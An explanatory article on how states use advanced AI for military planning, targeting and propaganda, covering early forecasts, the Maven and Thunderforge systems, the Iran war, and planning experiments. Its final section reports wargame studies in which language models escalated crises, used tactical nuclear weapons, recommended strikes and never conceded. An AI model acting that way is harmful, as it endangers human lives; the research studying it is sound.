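# State use of advanced AI for military planning and propaganda, and government funding of frontier systems

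## What has been predicted about states and advanced AI

Governments funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) long before chatbots existed, and ministries in many countries now buy AI products much as they buy other software. Some writers on the long-term future of AI expect states to go further once AI is powerful enough. They predict that states will want it for planning military operations and shaping what people believe, will fund its development on grounds of national security, and will end up controlling it. Versions of this prediction date back to at least 2009, when no one sold anything like the systems these writers had in mind. Companies now sell AI capable enough that parts of the prediction can be checked against evidence.

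### Frontier systems and their cost

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software that lets it act, for example by running code or searching files. The most capable models change over time, so the label only makes sense with a date.

The core of such a system is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Training a language model starts from random numbers. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. Later rounds reward the model for following instructions and finishing tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's approval. A customer who rents the model over the internet never receives the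 weights, and the developer can change the terms or end the service. Much of the argument about who controls a system depends on this difference.

Most of the expense of frontier systems is compute, meaning the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so training ten times the weights on ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation. Developers have accepted this because larger runs have fairly dependably produced more capable models. The chips come from very few makers and need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Experienced staff are scarce, many experimental runs produce nothing useful, and serving the finished model to customers uses additional compute every day.

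Private companies build nearly all frontier systems because they can hope to recover the cost of building them from customers. Universities can't do this, and a government could pay but would first have to find the chips and the people. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The superpowers compete largely with what the companies build.

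### Early statements of the expectation

The expectation grew out of a debate about whether arms control could slow the approach to an intelligence explosion. In this hypothetical process, AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better successors, which design better ones in turn, until progress is too fast for humans to supervise. Some authors favored regulation. Others replied that it would fail because jurisdictions compete, citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold.

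Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out strategic reasoning that later writers have mostly elaborated. They worried more about the pace of invention than about AI-directed combat, since a country slightly behind in drones can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology, far enough for the leader to disarm even a nuclear power safely. A state that wanted such a lead, or did not trust its rivals with one, would have strong reasons to push the research hard and to keep any system capable of starting an intelligence explosion under government control.

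This argument depends almost entirely on speed. If AI accelerates research only modestly, or if ideas leak quickly, a lead of a few months will not grow. Shulman and Armstrong used nuclear history to estimate a plausible gap. The first five nuclear powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed four years even with spies inside the American project. The comparison is suggestive at best, since a thief can copy model weights far faster than a country can build a plutonium industry. They also expected arms control to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, without rare materials or large, easily identified equipment. Frontier hardware has since become large and fairly easy to identify, which weakens that argument.

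Their reasoning also depends on states taking the potential of AI seriously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, but he expected them to start once eminent scientists came to believe that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be near. He thought governments could then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress, if they noticed it in time. He himself preferred international control.

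On Bostrom's account, a government that took over an AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one commenter calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars, still less than the world's militaries. The commenter therefore thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to plunder the world unpunished. A rapid and unexpected jump in capability seemed to be the firm's only way to avoid this.

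*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an early essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, makes the bluntest prediction. It expects the US military to confiscate the leading project from Google or Goldman Sachs at some point, unless the military is already ahead in secret. It also cites Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying that governments, once they are serious about AI, are "likely to out-resource any private company". The essay allows for exceptions if AI takes off before anyone realises, or if the developers stay hidden or move to a country where no one can seize their work.

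Early writers mostly reasoned as if governments would take over advanced AI projects soon after noticing them. Few of their scenarios included a long period in which officials knew about the technology, worried about it and bought subscriptions to it. The leading American developers grew very large with their government's knowledge and remained private, though the government could still take them over. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes private labs that believe they are close to superintelligence, and growing calls for deeper government involvement, including the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has forecast a government project.

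### Counting the projects

For years, discussion of states and advanced AI had almost no data behind it. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active project aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Few had military connections, and most of those were American academic groups funded partly by military research money.

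*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the survey with a wider search that included company and code databases. The researchers also recounted the projects for 2017, because a longer list in 2020 might only have reflected better searching. The table shows their three counts. A few projects belong to two kinds of institution, and the table omits some smaller categories.

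| | Baum's 2017 list, recoded | All projects known to be active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| In government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Identifiable military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Known to have none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not established | 33 | 58 | 61 |

Most of the nine military connections in 2020 were modest, typically a basic-research grant to a university group from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or the Office of Naval Research. Cyc, a company project, had done terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and a firm attached to the Soar project advertised military applications. Two Chinese projects had worked with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and concluded that no government seemed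 to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. Presidents and ministries were already making bold statements about AI, but Fitzgerald and colleagues took these to be about narrow AI, which does one kind of task.

Nine projects had known military links, but this does not mean the other 63 had none, since the researchers could not tell either way for 61 of them. They worked from open sources, mainly in English, so a secret military programme would not appear in the count, and Fitzgerald and colleagues call their total a lower bound. The count also gives a one-person hobby the same weight as DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, so project size is more informative. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne, and none of them was among the nine. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that the biggest visible projects in 2020 were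 not military, but they are not evidence of what governments did after chatbots brought the subject to wide attention.

Two details bear on whether funding a project gives a state control over it. The European Commission gave large-scale funding to the Human Brain Project, one of the Lausanne efforts, under rules that restricted the work to civil purposes. Eight of the nine projects with military connections gave the advancement of knowledge as a goal, and Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that the projects and their host institutions, rather than the militaries, had mainly set the goals. Stated goals are weak evidence, because a funder can steer work without changing them, but they don't support the assumption that funders control the projects they pay for.

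### Four separate claims

The expectation usually arrives as a single story. It contains four claims:

1. States will use advanced AI to plan military operations.
2. States will use it for information control, that is, to shape what people see, say and believe by propaganda, censorship or monitoring.
3. States will fund frontier systems.
4. Funding or using a frontier system will give a state control over it.

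The early literature supports these claims unevenly. Shulman and Armstrong give reasons for a state to fund and control AI research, but they say little about staff officers using a model to draft a plan, and they touch on information control only in a remark that a national monopoly on advanced AI might end in permanent totalitarianism. Aschenbrenner is more direct in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, where he warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to "enforce total control internally". People still use evidence for one claim to support another. For instance, they may take a defence contract with an AI company as a sign that the government is taking the company over.

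A defence ministry might rent a commercial model to compare supply routes for an exercise. The claim about planning would be true of this ministry, but the claims about propaganda, funding and control would be false. The ministry would not use the model for propaganda, and its subscription, though public money, would be far too small to decide whether the developer builds the next system. It would not hold the weights, and the developer could refuse it certain uses. Other combinations are possible. The ministry might use the model only to write propaganda, or its government might give a laboratory a large grant and never use the resulting system. If a law required every supplier to the state to hand over its weights, even an office that used a model only to translate tax forms would gain control of it, without any military planning, propaganda or development grant.

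Governments talk to citizens all the time, so any account of information control has to distinguish it from ordinary public information. A health ministry that puts a model on its website, under its own name, to answer questions about vaccination dates is providing public information. If the same ministry used the model to run thousands of invented personas praising its policies, that would be propaganda. Government advertising is harder to classify because it can be accurate and signed but still leave out relevant facts. Most cases can be settled by asking whether the state hides or misrepresents what it is doing, and whether it stops people from hearing anyone else, though some will remain arguable.

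Military planning is the staff work that turns a commander's aim into a chosen plan of operations with resources and a timetable. An autonomous weapon is a machine that selects and attacks targets without a person making each choice. Public argument about military AI has concentrated on these weapons, but Geist (2016) pointed out that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage targets. Errors in planning software affect the battlefield through the people who accept its advice, and one bad assumption can misdirect a whole force, whereas a faulty drone hits one wrong vehicle. Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve is near the boundary between the two, because an officer who approves a long list in seconds has left most of the choosing to the software.

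## How armed forces use AI in planning

Before a headquarters can move a division or open an air campaign, its staff has to find out where the targets are, which units are ready, when ships and trains run, how much weight each bridge and port can bear, and how much ammunition is in store. Much of this information sits in old computer systems that cannot exchange data. Staff officers spend hundreds of hours gathering it before they can analyse any of it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. Armed forces that buy AI for planning mostly want to reduce that time.

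### From mission to orders

Planning staffs usually receive a mission, analyse it, draft several courses of action (candidate plans), wargame and compare them, ask the commander to choose one, and then write the orders. For example, a corps headquarters might have to move a brigade to an allied port and have it defending a river line within ten days.

The staff first reads the order from higher headquarters, works out how much time it has and warns the units that will move. A language model can summarise the order, list its tasks and deadlines, and draft the warning. This work suits a model because the order contains all the necessary information, and an officer can check the result against it in a few minutes.

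Analysing the mission means working out what an order requires but doesn't state, such as fuel at the port or permission to fly over a third country. During the US war with Iran in 2026, engineers at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built a tool that collected State Department cables and summarised those on access, bases and overflight. Another tool summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. These figures come only from an interview with one official at the command, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*.

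The staff then drafts its courses of action. One might send the whole brigade by sea, while another might fly an advance party ahead to hold the river with borrowed artillery. A language model can write five drafts as easily as one, but they may differ only in wording. Officers then play out each draft move by move in a wargame, with one of them acting as the enemy. A model can take that role while a simulation calculates losses and delays, but only experiments can show whether it plays the enemy believably.

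Comparing the options is more mechanical. The staff scores each one on speed, risk and cost, and software can fill in the table of scores and re-sort the options when someone changes the weight given to a criterion. The commander chooses, but software can influence the choice through the order in which it lists the options and the details it leaves out.

Military orders are mostly text, with annexes on fuel, signals, medical care and other subjects. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write corps and division orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). This would save a lot of time if the new orders were as good as the old ones, but the official offered no evidence about their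 quality.

### The daily air plan

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes through the US joint air tasking cycle stage by stage to show how people, language models and ordinary software could divide the work. The cycle takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of flying.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Work | What software could do |
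|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Turn strategy into direction for the air component | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60–36 | Build and rank the target list | Keep one current list in place of many spreadsheets and slides |
| Choosing weapons | 48–18, shared with allocation | Match weapons and aircraft to each target | Gather the facts; experienced people still decide |
| Allocation | 48–18, shared with choosing weapons | Fit all the missions to the available aircraft, crews and tankers | Compute the schedule |
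| Orders | 18–12 | Set call signs, frequencies, routes and refuelling times | Generate nearly all of it |

Allocation suits an algorithm because it resembles parcel delivery. A limited fleet has to carry weapons from bases to targets, and companies such as FedEx and Amazon solve similar problems every day. Late changes also disrupt the plan most at this stage. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before flying starts. If the commander adds a target after that, its aircraft have to come from another mission, their refueling tanker has to move, and the changes spread through the rest of the plan. This delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw it happen. They think an algorithm could produce a new schedule in minutes, so that allocation, including human review, might take a few hours instead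 of 12 to 18.

Language models have a fairly small part in this design because the main orders are rigidly formatted documents meant for machines, and existing programs can generate them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would use a language model for the special instructions that aircrew read, and for versions of the documents that the US can release to allies. They doubt that software can reliably match weapons to targets.

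The system is a proposal by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found US Air Force digital tools for parts of the cycle but none that manages all of it. They think data is a harder problem than programming, because units keep much of what planners need in their own spreadsheets and slides, which go out of date. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner elsewhere with yesterday's copy may still send aircraft to bomb it.

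### Whether a language model can do the calculations

Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, argues that commercial language models cannot do the calculations central to a plan. A large raid needs aircraft, sensors and munitions to arrive from many places in a strict order, sometimes within seconds of one another. In Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, he says models such as Anthropic's Claude cannot balance these demands or reason about time, space and physics. Markoff co-founded Smack Technologies, which is building a military model as an alternative, so he stands to gain from the argument. The worry is still reasonable, because a language model produces likely text, and a flight time that looks likely can be wrong.

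The usual answer to concerns about a language model's arithmetic is that it can call other software to do the calculations. The model turns an officer's request into a structured query that lists the aircraft, targets, time window and fuel limits. A scheduling program solves the problem and returns numbers, which the model writes up in sentences. Much of the calculating software already exists. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for this work, calculates flying times and finds available weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

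I think the reply deals with the arithmetic but moves the risk into the query.

If an officer asks for strikes before dawn and the model enters the wrong time zone, the scheduler will schedule them for the wrong time, even if it makes no errors of its own. Officers can reduce this risk by checking the model's query to the scheduler as well as the answer. Tool use helps less with Markoff's other complaint, that no training data exists for a third world war, because a scheduler cannot predict how the enemy will respond.

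### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained image-recognition models to pick out objects of interest and point analysts towards them. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. The Maven Smart System is the platform that grew out of this work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and the Pentagon's public demonstrations give a fairly clear picture of how data moves through it:

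1. Feeds bring in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly units. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models label possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a detection on the shared map and nominates it as a target.
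4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using time, distance and fuel.
5. An officer approves or rejects the strike.
6. The order goes to the unit, and sensors watch the result.

Language models were added later. Palantir agreed with Anthropic in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks, where users could query documents and detections in ordinary language. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) states that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has sought other suppliers since a dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions.

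In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the steps from detecting a target to striking it. He said decision-makers used to have eight or nine systems to look at every day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He described the middle step as coming up with a "course of action", which to a planning staff means a whole candidate plan but in his demonstration meant choosing a weapon for one target. Much of the public evidence for AI in military planning is actually about targeting.

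Maven's best-known result, also in targeting, comes from exercises in which about 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war. The hundredfold difference in staff probably overstates Maven's benefit, because it compares exercises with a real war. The corps also needed practice with the system. Its first experiment, in 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

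Maven grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026, and a senior official put the figure at over 100,000 that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to commands at every level. Its previous licence had covered selected units on a secret network. An unnamed source told DefenseScoop that the new licence covers unclassified, secret and top secret versions (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

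In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formal acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, so its funding is steadier and it is harder to cancel. The Maven Smart System is easily confused with an earlier program of record called Maven, which dates from 2023, when part of the original project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (DefenseScoop, 2026).

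### Thunderforge and GenAI.mil

Thunderforge comes closer than Maven to planning in the strict sense, because its intended tools cover nearly every step of the staff process except the commander's choice of a course of action. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave the company Scale AI a contract for a prototype. Anduril, a defence company, was to supply data-sharing software, while Microsoft and Scale AI were to supply the language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted tools that summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks.

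The first versions were for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that plan for war with China and Russia. Their staffs were to use them to design campaigns and allocate resources across a whole theatre, at several levels of classification. The contract shows what the military wanted to buy, but not how good the resulting plans are. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a project called Agent Network, which is partly for campaign planning and is co-led by Indo-Pacific Command.

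GenAI.mil is a general office platform that opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The new chatbots run at Impact Level 5, a security grade for sensitive but unclassified information, so staff can use them for personnel files, contracts and routine logistics, but not for classified war plans.

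In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes the terms of the agreements. In the same announcement, the Pentagon credited GenAI.mil with hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Two weeks later, Stanley told Congress that the platform's agent-building tool had deployed over 60,000. The two counts may cover different things, but the gap is a good reason to treat adoption figures as rough. User counts also include people who use the platform for administrative tasks, such as drafting leave requests.

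### The Iran war and the Venezuela raid

The United States began its air war on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026, and officials have openly discussed Maven's role. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that officials also claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and about 6 million pages of text processed each day.

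Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* cites a Pentagon spokesperson's figure of about 20 billion tokens a day at peak use. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. The spokesperson also said Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said humans always make the final decision on what to shoot.

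These statements show that US forces used Maven heavily, but they are weaker evidence of how much difference it made. In one document Stanley claims that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours", without defining either measure. A high count of targets also does not show that the targets were well chosen.

In September, Stanley said his department was very good at tactical uses but could not yet connect its supply data well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. The war had exposed the need to plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

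Press reports claim more than the officials do. According to the Washington Examiner, the Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and gave their precise locations. But a former senior defence official said in DefenseScoop that people had wrongly concluded from Stanley's demonstration that AI was running the war.

Much less is public about the use of AI in Venezuela. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Operation Absolute Resolve. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Pentagon officials declined to confirm this, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said publicly that Anthropic officials had called Palantir after the raid to ask whether their models had been used. His account shows that Anthropic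 thought it possible, but not whether Claude drafted any of the plan, summarised intelligence or did something more trivial.

### Other armed forces

NATO has bought Maven too, and the Pentagon is advising several allies on similar systems. Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group these with Maven as software that gathers and sorts intelligence to support decisions, usually about targets.

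They also cite accounts of Chinese experiments with decision-support systems at both the strategic and the tactical level. The experiments show that China's armed forces are interested in such tools, but not that Chinese headquarters rely on them every day, as American headquarters do. Procurement records are similarly limited, since a tender shows what a unit wanted to buy and not whether the product worked. For China, then, there is evidence of intent to plan with advanced AI, but much less evidence of routine use.

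### Who planned the strike?

Suppose software ranks 300 targets overnight and matches a weapon to each. In the morning, an officer approves all 300 in 50 minutes, spending ten seconds on each. The officer has authorised every strike, which US officials say a human always does, but it would be odd to say the officer planned them.

The commander planned the campaign by deciding its aim, its pace and the kinds of target that mattered most. The people who wrote the ranking rules also shaped it, perhaps without knowing where the rules would be used. The software did most of the planning of individual strikes, because it selected the building, the missile and the time for each one. The commander and the officer, not the software, remain responsible for the decision to use force.

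The answer changes if the officer checks the evidence behind doubtful targets, rejects some and changes the weapons for others. Fudan University's analysis argues that human judgement is meaningful only when operators have adequate information, enough time, a real power of veto and traceable records. A low rejection rate cannot show whether these conditions hold, because it could result from either an excellent target list or an inattentive officer. A headquarters could tell the two apart by planting known errors in exercise lists and counting how many its officers catch.

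The published totals from Iran are not enough to work out how long reviews took, because that depends on how many people did the reviewing and how evenly they spread their time. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. At that rate, one officer on a 12-hour shift would have had about two minutes for each target, while 20 officers sharing the work would have had about 42 minutes.

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

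Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, speaking anonymously, blamed a combination of failures. They told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time for finalising targets, and also cited gaps in the intelligence, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI (the report also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). In March, other officials had told the New York Times that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Both accounts could be true if the human error included relying on the software for a check it did not perform.

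Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same Bloomberg report, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike came to light, the company built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

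## How well AI plans, and how it behaves in simulated crises

Officials' figures from the Iran war don't show whether AI can produce good plans. Researchers and the US Air Force have run experiments to find out.

### What makes a plan good

Planners usually judge a course of action on four criteria. The force must be able to carry it out with the troops, transport and time it has. Success must achieve the commander's aim. Any loss of life or equipment, and any political damage, must be acceptable given what the plan would gain. The plan must also differ enough from the other options to give the commander a real choice.

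In the earlier example, a brigade has to be defending a river line within ten days. A plan that needs six ships is not feasible if the corps has four. A plan that lands the brigade safely and leaves it at the port is feasible but does not get the river defended. A short cut through a neutral country might do more political damage than holding the river would justify. Five drafts that all send the brigade by sea, on slightly different dates, amount to one option.

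Speed has some value, because a late plan can be useless and officers can use the time saved to check the work. But a program can write a plan in eight seconds that requires two more ships than are available. The number of options is a worse measure, since a commander can weigh only a handful and someone has to discard the rest. Feasibility is the easiest of the four qualities to test because much of it is arithmetic, so experiments tend to show more about feasibility than about whether a plan is worth carrying out.

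### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The closest thing to a direct contest between software and human staffs is DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, which the US Air Force ran three times in 2025. In the first round, in April, participants had two weeks to develop working software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The July and September rounds compared software with people.

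| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to a target | Solve varied problems across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum |
| Software teams | Six from industry, one from the Air Force | Six from industry, one from the Air Force |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
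| Options produced | 10 by software, 3 by people | More by software, no count given |
| Workable options | Software "on par" with people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

In the July round, as in the Maven demonstration, a "course of action" meant only a weapon matched to a target. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the series, said not all of the software's options were viable. He gave the example of a tool recommending an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud over the target.

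The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software matched human accuracy after two weeks of development, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. Checking would be worthwhile because one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, a rate at which 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. The Air Force said a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations above 90%.

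The 97% and 48% figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account of the September experiment. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. His team had put the crews under stress and deliberately chosen problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, and the crews forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written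 parts of the briefing so that its software could use them.

The comparison is also between the best tool and the human crews as a whole, and the Air Force judged its own experiment. Neither account defines a workable plan or gives the number of plans scored. The software had trouble with weather in July, but the September test included weather only through airfield closures and delays that organisers announced manually, so the result does not show that the developers had fixed the problem.

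On this evidence, software with well-prepared data can solve short tactical problems much faster than people working on unfamiliar problems, and sometimes better. But drafting options was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for developing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force planned another series for 2026.

### Tests of judgement and staff work

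Other researchers have tested language models without human opponents. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT (2024), an early system that took a mission in text or images and returned courses of action within seconds. COA-GPT's developers scored the plans by the results of simulated battles. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that scoring plans by enemy casualties or captured ground can reward wasteful attrition.

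Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored both tactical quality and compliance with the laws of war. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law. Small models that could run on a device in the field broke it at rates approaching 70%. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first reduced violations, while withholding some of the military intelligence made performance much worse. A simulated battle can easily miss whether a plan is acceptable, because an illegal plan may still win.

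In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested models on mission analysis alone. Most of them work at Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract, though the results do not make the models look good. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 things that a sound analysis should contain or avoid. Twenty models read the packets and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another language model marked.

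A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each required item it includes, depending on the item's importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake. Its score is the total divided by the points available, so a perfect brief scores 1. Suppose a brief includes all three required items, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, but makes a 9-point mistake. It scores (9 + 5 + 2 − 9) / 16, or about 0.44. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62% of the items right.

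Across all the models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. About six in ten failures were plain omissions. One brief cited the same passage three times, which named seven partner governments, but wrote only of "willing regional partners", so an officer reading it would not know which governments to contact. Models did worst at listing what the commander still needed to know before deciding, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. A typical brief also made three to five of the listed mistakes.

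The 62% is hard to interpret because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison, and an experienced staff might score 90% or 60%. Four planners marked a sample of the models' work. Their marks agreed only moderately with one another, and the marking model's marks agreed with theirs about as well.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Other research puts language models in the role of national leaders or their advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated in sudden, unpredictable ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts,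 and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each threshold.

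| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages come from only 14 games per model, counting a game twice when a model played itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. The two all-out wars that GPT-5.2 started were accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one, though in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step. No model ever chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

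GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision about whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country that could not strike back. Launching guaranteed victory, and the model was told that the country's leaders expected to win. In the version where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless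 of language.

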